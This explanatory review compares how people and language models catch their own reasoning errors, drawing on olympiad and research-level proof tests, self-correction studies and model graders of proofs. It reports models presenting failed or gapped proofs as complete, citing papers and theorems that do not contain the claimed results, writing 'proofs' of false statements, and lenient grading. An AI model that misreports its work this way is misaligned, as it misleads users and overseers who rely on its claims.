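Outside mathematics, people are often too sure of themselves. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people answering general-knowledge questions were wrong too often when they felt certain, and were willing to bet money that they were right. A sense of progress can also mislead people solving problems. In 1986, Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate how close they felt to solving puzzles that depend on a sudden insight. Those who reported getting steadily closer were more likely to give a wrong answer.

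But people's confidence still gives some indication of whether they are wrong. Wim De Neys and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a well-known trick question. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people say 10 cents, although the answer is 5 cents. People who gave the wrong answer were less confident than they were on a similar question without the trap. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong, but not strongly enough to redo the sum.

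So one shouldn't assume that people know when they have failed. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues say in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) that olympiad contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the paper doesn't measure this. It may well be true of trained contestants, but they are a very select group.

### People and models on the same problems

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed direct comparison of people and models. The researchers recruited people online to think aloud while working on 30 problems that needed no special knowledge, and collected 1,346 usable records from 236 people. Ten problems were mathematical word problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. Fifteen open models, none with more than 70 billion parameters, worked on every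 problem once, producing 450 chains of thought.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored every record for 28 features of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Longer records tend to show more of everything, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length. These are the averages for four features that bear on catching errors:

| Feature | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
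|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a particular step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |

Models checked their work and backtracked more than people did in correct answers, but less in wrong ones. The coherence scores differed even more. When people went wrong, their reasoning usually became muddled, and some said they were bad at this kind of problem. The models' reasoning was almost as coherent as usual when they were wrong, so a reader would have had less warning of the error.

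On the open-ended cases, people monitored their work about as much as on the word problems, and talked more about their goals and limits. Models did less of all three. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves through training on verifiable rewards, so they do it mainly where an answer can be recomputed. That fits the data, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't vary the training.

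In a much larger set of model records without human counterparts, models most often started building a solution straight away, but in successful attempts they tended to pick out the relevant facts first. Schoenfeld saw a similar pattern in students. On problems with a fixed procedure, backtracking was associated with failure, perhaps because a model backtracks more when its attempt is already going wrong.

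This comparison has several limitations. Only about 38% of the human answers counted as right. The reported averages imply about 80% for the models, so the columns for wrong model answers rest on roughly 90 records. An answer counted as wrong if GPT-4.1 rated it worse than a reference answer. On a problem about what to do when a friend is slow to answer texts, a rambling spoken reply may be rated below a tidy written one. People also leave familiar steps unsaid when they talk, so they may have checked more than the transcripts show. The comparison covers ordinary adults and open models from 2025, not experts or the strongest models of 2026.

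A second line of work compares the effort that models and people put into the same problems. Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025) that the length of a model's chain of thought predicts how long people spend on a problem. This held across four kinds of reasoning. Within each kind, models produced longer chains for the problems that took people longer, and the kinds of task that took people longest also had longer chains on average.

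Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether this match depends on how much a model reasons. They ran two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six tasks at three effort settings. The match with human times stayed about the same, so telling a model to think more doesn't make its distribution of effort more or less like a person's.

The match doesn't hold for every pair of problems. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result, although the second task includes the first. A correlation across a large set of problems can hold despite many such exceptions. But it is weak evidence about how well either people or models catch errors, because both can spend a long time on a hard problem and miss the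 same mistake.

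## What did the tests of written proofs find, and do the findings still hold?

In early 2025, leading reasoning models failed most olympiad proof problems and nearly always presented their failed proofs as complete. Scores then rose, and by July 2026 several systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the top contest for school students. But false claims of success have continued. On research problems in 2026, models still submitted many wrong proofs, although a few of these included a note about gaps.

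### The test on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives strong high-school students six problems over two days and requires full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 problems. Each model attempted each problem four times, for a total of 264 attempts. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models couldn't have seen the solutions in training.

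Four people graded the proofs. All had been on a national IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of 7, with partial credit, so a set of six was worth 42 points. They saw only the final write-ups, not the chains of thought. The researchers also had three models grade the same solutions. These are the average totals:

| Model tested | Graded by people | Graded by Claude 3.7 | Graded by o3-mini | Graded by o4-mini |
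|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
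| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

Human graders gave the best model 30% of the points and seven of the eleven models less than 5%. The top four models got most of their points on the two easiest problems, 1 and 4. The seven weakest models made 168 attempts in total, and only one, by Grok 3 on problem 1, received full marks.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues mention two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at problem 2, in which it admitted it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. The researchers had told the models that judges would grade the proofs and that skipping important steps would lose them points, but hadn't invited them to say when they were stuck. The graders didn't see the chains of thought, so the test can't show whether a model noticed a flaw while working but didn't mention it in the write-up.

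For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first error and sorted it into one of four types. Faulty logic was the most common. On problem 2, for example, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then treated it as proved for all. Other solutions rested on unproved assumptions. On problem 4, for instance, o3-mini tacitly assumed that a point lay outside a circle. Models also called crucial steps "trivial" without proving them, and o3-mini did this especially often. The models made few mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, except for the original DeepSeek-R1. Its May version made no serious ones.

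The remaining type of error was a strategy that could never have worked. A model often used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. In Problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob, most models argued from the start that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy. Voting between attempts would not have helped here. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tried several strategies within one attempt, but it explored each so briefly that it reached no valid conclusion.

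Petrov and colleagues attribute some of the models' habits to training that rewards only a final answer. Many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. Problem 5 asks for all positive integers k that make a certain expression an integer. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies, then wrongly reasoned that the answer had to be a single number and boxed only 2. Models also checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always holds, a habit that answer-only rewards don't discourage. The explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't vary the training.

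When Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with a problem, it often cited theorems that don't seem to exist, including in all four of its attempts at problem 6.

The model graders had the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer, but still gave far too many points. Averaged over the eleven models, human graders awarded 4.6 points out of 42, compared with 9.4 from o4-mini, 17.5 from Claude 3.7 and 18.7 from o3-mini. o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, one of the weakest models, perhaps because QwQ's simpler solutions were easier to follow. o4-mini came closest to the human grades, but it overrated the four OpenAI models by more than 8 points on average and the other seven by less than 3. A model that misses the flaws in a proof even when given a correct solution is unlikely to catch them in its own work.

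Accounts of this study give different figures because the researchers kept adding models. The first version, from March 2025, covered six models, none of which reached 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then raised the best score to about 25%, and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 30%. The five later entries were not fully anonymous to the graders. Three of these models (o3, o4-mini and the newer DeepSeek-R1) came out after the problems were public, so their training data may have included solutions.

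### Olympiad scores since then

At the IMO in July 2025, expert graders working with Balunovic and colleagues gave the best publicly available model slightly less than 40%. Unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did much better, each earning a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

By the 2026 USAMO, a public model had earned nearly full marks. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* describes the results from MathArena, which also graded the 2025 contests. The models tested averaged 93.5% on problem 4, the easiest, but only 49.4% on problem 6. Three models, including GPT-5.4 itself, graded the proofs in a partly automated process. MathArena designed the process to limit favouritism, and model graders in 2026 are much stronger than o3-mini was. Even so, the 95% isn't directly comparable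 with the previous year's 30%, because people did all the grading for that score.

The 2026 IMO provides firmer evidence. RedNote, the Chinese company also known as Xiaohongshu, submitted its model's solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and received full marks. Huawei also announced a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 666 human contestants scored full marks, and that the companies received the problems after the students had finished.

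| Contest | Model | Score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 of 42 | Former olympiad contestants |
| IMO 2025 | Best public model | Just under 40% | Expert graders |
| IMO 2025 | Unreleased Google DeepMind model | 35 of 42 | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | Unreleased OpenAI model | 35 of 42 | Former IMO medallists |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | About 95% | Three models, including GPT-5.4 |
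| IMO 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers |
| IMO 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | 30 of 42 | Official IMO graders |
| IMO 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 42 of 42 | Another model, reviewed by three former medallists |

The last row comes from *AutoFyn Technical Report* by Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), who ran five models on the 2026 problems. They gave 7 points only for a complete argument, and none if the proof left out a step it depended on. In its maker's coding tool, Claude Fable 5 solved every problem and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 40 points, while three weaker models averaged between 20 and 28. None of the weaker models solved problem 3 in any of 18 runs, half of which used a more elaborate harness. The claim that reasoning models can't write rigorous olympiad proofs therefore no longer holds for the strongest models, but it still applies to some widely used ones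 on the hardest problems.

A system can win a gold medal and still accept flawed proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes the Nemotron system, which generated many candidate proofs and used a verifier to choose among them. It submitted a proof for each of the six problems. The official graders gave four of them full marks and gave one point each to the other two, on problems 3 and 6, which the system's own search had also accepted.

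### Research problems

Olympiad problems have short solutions that a very good student can find in a few hours. The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, instead uses problems that came up in research. The contributors have solved these problems but kept the solutions private, so a model can't have seen the answers.

The organisers released the first ten problems on February 5, 2026 and let anyone try them. According to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organisers' own trials with AI models produced confident-sounding proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. A sketch of the solution to another problem was in a web archive, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps. OpenAI worked for a week with unreleased models and feedback from human experts,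 and thought six of its ten solutions were probably right. Within hours, mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

This first batch had no formal grading, and some solutions were almost impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, without human help, and recruited 30 expert referees. The referees reviewed the proofs as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one. They could accept a solution as essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A gap counted as minor only if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a further check.

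Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) published the verdicts in June in *First Proof Second Batch*. Four systems produced 39 solutions, of which 17 passed, 3 needed major revisions and 19 failed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working alone, passed on five problems. ProofCouncil, a harness that a team from Zurich and Aarhus built mostly on the same model, passed on six and lost a seventh to a technical fault. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, and one proof impressed the referees with a method that the human authors hadn't used. The pass rate probably understates how well the models do on research problems in general, because the organisers had first confirmed that several leading models couldn't solve any of these ten in half an hour.

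The referees repeatedly criticized the proofs for covering routine steps in meticulous detail but passing quickly over the hardest one, often with an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation. Models in 2025 had called such steps trivial. By 2026 they were more likely to cite a paper, which is harder to check because the reader has to look it up.

In the clearest example, problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove. It credited the theorem to an older paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. On problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) both relied on two lemmas (intermediate results) that they credited to papers that don't contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. Both systems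 run on the same model, so their errors on this problem probably share a cause.

The error on problem 5 was harder to spot, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble finding it. The proof depended on a property that had to hold at every starting point, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result that guarantees it only at almost every starting point. That difference was the problem's central difficulty. The model called this step the key point and claimed that its proof was complete and unconditional.

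### What the failed proofs claimed

The editors' summaries of the second batch often note whether a failed solution included a statement that it was incomplete. Of the 22 solutions that failed or needed major revisions, four clearly included one. One of these, ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4, made real progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. A fifth was introduced as a partial solution but mostly read like a complete one. In a sixth, the text suggested that the model had detected a problem. The summaries mention no such statement in the other 16.

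That is still more than in the USAMO test, where Petrov and colleagues singled out two concessions among more than 200 failed attempts. But four of the six concessions came from one system, Princeton's Momus, which passed on only one problem. Momus malfunctioned during the test, and its controlling software inserted disclaimers into some of the output, so some of these concessions may have come from the software rather than the model.

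The summaries don't record ChatGPT 5.5 Pro admitting any of its five failures. OpenAI's prompt for the test may have contributed, since it instructed the model to work very hard and not to "return until a complete proof is achieved". Taken literally, this instruction rules out reporting failure.

For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers changed the incentive. Wrong answers now received negative scores and a blank received zero. First Proof (2026) says that the aim was to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. The systems had 24 hours and no human input, and 30 reviewers graded the anonymous solutions. These are the results for correctness, leaving aside citations and style:

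| System | Main models | Correct | Not correct | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank earns nothing. (The actual scores had finer gradations.) Under this rule, a system should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Siege would finish with 1 point and MerLean with −2, although MerLean solved more problems. Humanize would get −10, whereas ten blanks would have earned it zero.

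Only Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left any problems blank. The other four systems submitted a solution to every problem, and 20 of these 40 solutions were wrong. A submission isn't always a claim of success, since a system can say that its proof is partial, as happened in several papers in June. But a system gains little under these rules by submitting a proof it says is incomplete. Although Siege was selective, only three of its five submissions were right, a slightly lower rate than that of GPT-6 Astra, which answered every problem.

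Humanize's result is surprising because its base model, Kimi K3, has done well elsewhere. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), a system using Kimi K3 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO in a form that software can check. The software rejects any proof with a gap, and the system can try again. In the First Proof test, Humanize had to write proofs for human readers, and every one contained major errors. The research problems in that test were also much harder, so the lack of a proof checker may explain only part of the difference.

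The verdict on a research proof also depends on who grades it. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Ansatz, a newer UCLA system, on the second batch. Ansatz's own model verifier accepted full solutions to nine of the ten problems, including problem 4, on which none of the four official systems had made substantial progress. Human referees had passed UCLA's earlier harness on five problems. Ansatz may be the better system, and it had longer to search, but the paper says that its results are distinct from expert validation.

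### "Proofs" of false statements

The statements that models failed to prove in all these tests were usually true. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev asked models to prove false ones. They took problems from 2025 contests and altered each statement to make it false but still plausible. A good answer says that the statement is false. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" the false statement 29% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time.

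When the researchers told the models to check whether the problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek's rate fell to about 36%. The GPT models improved much less. DeepSeek could evidently detect many of the false statements but hadn't checked for them without the instruction. People show a similar gap between what they can do and what they usually do when they judge their own arguments.

Results from 2026 suggest that strong models are now good at recognizing false statements, at least when the wording leaves the question open. Problem 7 in First Proof's second batch asked whether a certain geometric object always has a property called contractibility. It doesn't, and all four systems found a valid counterexample. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related claim before looking for a counterexample, which they found immediately.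 Weaker systems still choose the wrong answer, as Momus did on problems 1 and 8, and it wrote a proof of that answer each time.

These problems asked the models whether a statement was true. *BrokenMath* put more pressure on them to accept a statement by asking for a proof, which implies that someone has already checked it. A user who mistakenly believes a statement will usually ask for a proof, so the *BrokenMath* wording is closer to situations where an unnoticed error does harm.

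### Errors in OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 of these results as counterexamples, which again shows that a strong model doesn't simply try to prove whatever it reads. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* set out a procedure for revising the papers, and revisions were soon needed.

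OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. People often catch such slips in their own calculations. By October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, 14 more proofs had needed repairs, which they call normal for research at this level. If the three withdrawals and 14 repairs each involved a different manuscript, about 2% of the manuscripts had known errors. The true share is probably higher, since four days isn't long enough for mathematicians to read 722 papers closely.

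For 42% of the results, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The check catches any sign error that breaks the argument, but it can miss a mistake in translating the problem into Lean. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof establishes exactly the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the one they meant.

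The low error rate also doesn't show how often the model mistakes a bad proof for a good one. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. For the rest, the model may have reported that it failed, or produced wrong proofs that OpenAI's checks filtered out. The published papers would be the same either way, even though the model would have been much better at checking its own work in the first case.

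## Can a model find the mistake when it is asked to check a finished answer?

In 2023, leading models usually scored lower after reviewing their own answers, because they made more right answers wrong than they corrected. Reasoning models can now pinpoint most mistakes in short, simple solutions, but they are less reliable on hard proofs. On a set of university-level proofs from July 2026, GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the invalid ones and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%.

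### Why reviewing made answers worse in 2023

Huang and colleagues used three prompts. The model first answered a question, then reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again with the feedback in view. Nobody told it whether it had been right. These are the scores on grade-school word problems, in per cent:

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
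| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Scores on common-sense questions also fell. GPT-3.5 answered the full set of word problems, but the other models answered only 200, so GPT-4's first drop is a net loss of eight correct answers.

After two reviews, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the word problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. It changed its answers more often on the common-sense questions. The wrong options in those questions are usually related to the question, and a request to look for problems can push a model towards one of them.

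Earlier researchers had reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang and colleagues found that two of these teams had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. In a third study, on a constrained writing task, the score rose from 44 to 67 after self-correction, but the first prompt had given the model less information than the feedback prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

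In another test, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to the word problems. After two rounds and nine responses in total, they scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. A review method therefore has to beat other uses of the same computation as well as the model's first answer.

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied that the wording of the review prompt had caused much of the damage. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer and improve it, the model wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify the answer, it kept "field".

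Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token each time instead of choosing partly at random. Under these conditions, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.92% to between 76.00% and 76.49%, depending on whether it gave its verdict before or after its reasons. That is a gain of one to seven correct answers out of 1,221.

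Huang and colleagues had also tried neutral wording at zero temperature. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to "verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", its score on 200 word problems fell by only one. With the same request, Llama 2's score on the common-sense questions fell from 64% to 24%. So careful wording can prevent most of the harm in a stronger model, but neither study found that it improved scores much.

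### The arithmetic of a review round

Let a be the model's accuracy before the review, k the chance that it keeps a right answer, and f the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The new accuracy is

a′ = a · k + (1 − a) · f

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 10% of its wrong ones. The review then spoils four right answers and fixes two wrong ones, so the score falls to 78. If the model fixes 30% of its wrong answers, it gains six and loses four, and the score rises to 82. It breaks even when f is 20%, or in general when

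f = a(1 − k) / (1 − a)

The more answers a model gets right at first, the more it can spoil when it checks them. If it starts with 95 right answers out of 100 and keeps 95% of them, it has to fix 95% of its wrong answers to keep the same score. On the word problems, GPT-4 started with 191 right answers out of 200 and ended with 183. It must have spoiled at least 8 right answers, and at most 17 if it fixed all 9 wrong ones. That is fairly careful checking, but not careful enough to maintain an initial score of 95.5%.

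An answer key that stops the review whenever the answer is right makes k equal to 1, so the score can't fall.

GPT-4 had more trouble checking its answers to puzzles and planning problems. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had it solve problems, criticise its own solutions and try again, for up to 15 rounds. One task was to make 24 from four numbers, as in (8 − 4) × (7 − 1). Another was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and a third was to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. On nearly all the tasks, GPT-4 did worse with this loop than without it, because it often rejected valid solutions.

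When a program checked the answers instead, scores rose substantially. Stechly and colleagues kept most of the gain when they removed the program's comments and asked GPT-4 the same question again until the program accepted an answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several attempts and a reliable checker, rather than from learning what was wrong.

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so many people expected self-review to work. Checking a colouring, for example, only requires looking at each connection in turn. Stechly and colleagues argue that checking is easier in the sense that an algorithm needs fewer steps, which may not apply to a model that answers by retrieving something similar to what it has seen. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that GPT-4 was unreliable at a task requiring many small, exact comparisons.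 Later models are much better at such tasks.

### Finding the faulty step

Tyen and colleagues tested how well models locate mistakes, using 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The five tasks were sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logic puzzles, arithmetic and closing a sequence of brackets. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, with almost perfect agreement. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the exact location in only 52.9% of cases.

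That was its score when it judged each step separately. This found more mistakes than judging a whole solution at once, but also raised more false alarms in sound solutions, probably because each extra judgement is another chance to flag a mistake.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of its first mistake and had it rewrite the solution from there. It fixed 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when given a random location. Rewriting also occasionally spoiled answers that were right despite a mistake in the solution. On the swapped-objects task, PaLM 2 fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Tyen and colleagues point out that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

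The finding that models can't locate mistakes is now out of date, at least for tasks like these. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the same test to reasoning models. The table shows how often each model found the exact location, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-4 | o3 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | Qwen3-30B, reasoning version |
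|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 88.7 | 73.5 | 15.2 | 38.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 40.7 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 57.2 | 76.8 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Swapped objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 64.3 | 50.7 | 2.8 | 50.8 |

GPT-4's scores here are lower than its best because it judged each solution as a whole. The two Qwen models are the same size, but the reasoning version did much better on three tasks and about equally well on arithmetic and swapped objects. Training a model to reason at length therefore seems to help it locate mistakes in some kinds of problem but not others.

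The test is easy for a model like o3 because the solutions average between 5 and 25 steps and a much weaker model made the mistakes. o3 could probably solve most of these problems itself and look for the first line that disagrees with its own working. That comparison can't reveal a mistake that comes from o3's own misunderstanding of the problem.

DeepSeek's ordinary chat model was the strongest of the three models that Li tested on their own errors, getting only 30 of the 500 word problems wrong. It recognised 17 of these errors and repaired 5, a lower repair rate than that of GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku. Li's explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer arithmetic slips, so its remaining errors are deeper ones, such as misreading the problem. This is plausible, since people also catch slips more easily than wrong methods. But with only 30 errors, the true repair rate could be anywhere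 from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both other models' rates, and the models classified their own errors.

Li also asked each model to locate the error, then gave it the location it chose as a hint. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%, while DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8. Tyen and colleagues' hints had helped because they gave the correct location. A false hint directs the model to a sound step and probably also leads it to treat the faulty one as correct. All three models are old and none is a reasoning model, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

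One way to help a model locate its mistake is to make the steps easier to refer to. Samanta and colleagues had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write their solutions in numbered steps, one at a time, then name the first incorrect step in each wrong solution. The researchers judged these choices against the consensus of three Claude models, which is an imperfect standard.

A model can restart from correct work if it identifies the first wrong step or any step before it. The models identified such a step in 36% to 90% of cases when the steps were numbered, and in 17% to 67% when the same solutions were written as continuous text. The larger models did best. Restarts from correct work reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as restarts that still contained the mistake. Some of that difference may arise because the problems where a model can find its mistake are also easier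 for it to solve.

Samanta and colleagues then removed the outside verdict, so the model also had to decide whether its answer was wrong. On average, this loop fixed 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. If these rates stayed constant, the loop would raise a score of 50% to 53.5%, leave a score of about 73% unchanged, and lower a score of 90% to 87.6%. The rates will vary with the model and the problems.

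Across all the checks, the models approved about three-quarters of the right answers, but false alarms, where a model rejects a right answer, became much more common in later rounds of the loop. One likely reason is that answers leave the loop as soon as the model approves them, so the right answers that remain in later rounds tend to be the ones it finds hard to recognise.

### How well models judge other models' proofs

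The tasks discussed so far have short solutions with answers that a program can check. A proof is harder to judge, because a step can be true but unjustified, or wrong but easy to fix. In 2025, AI models that graded weak olympiad proofs gave them far too many points. Newer models grade more accurately, but many are still too lenient.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems in *AdvancedMathBench*. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training marked each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, since the first error is often a harmless slip. They separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from errors that a small correction would fix. This is a better standard for proofs than marking only the first faulty step.

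A judge then had to decide whether each proof was valid and explain why. Another model compared the explanation with the mathematicians' notes, and its assessments matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time. These are the results for five of the eleven judges, in per cent:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
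| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

A judge that accepted everything would score 100% in the first column and zero in the other two. Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b tended to accept proofs too readily, although Opus is far better than gpt-oss-120b at writing them. GPT-5.5 tended to be strict. In 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected, its objection was minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. Mathematicians also disagree about omissions, so some of these rejections may reflect a different standard rather than a misunderstanding.

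The last column shows that judges often rejected a bad proof without correctly explaining what was wrong with it, which a reader would need to know to repair it. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave a good explanation for only 55%. The mathematics students who rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reasons did the same.

Most of the flaws that GPT-5.5 missed were unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims or missing parts. Kong and colleagues note that it seldom left its own proofs incomplete, and conclude that a model can avoid an error in its own writing and still overlook it in someone else's. They may be right, but the comparison is inexact because the proofs GPT-5.5 wrote had a different mix of errors from the proofs it judged.

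Kong and colleagues directly compared how well eleven models wrote and judged proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the correlation between proof writing and the combined score for judging valid and invalid proofs was only 0.21, partly because GPT-5.5, the best at writing proofs, rejected nearly half of the valid ones on these problems.

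Before the experts marked these proofs, Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each one several times and removed those that were easy to judge. The remaining proofs were harder to judge than usual, so the results probably overstate how often the same judges would err on ordinary proofs. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra and later models.

Judges do better on olympiad proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy was only 71.5% on Kong and colleagues' harder proofs, even with more reasoning effort.

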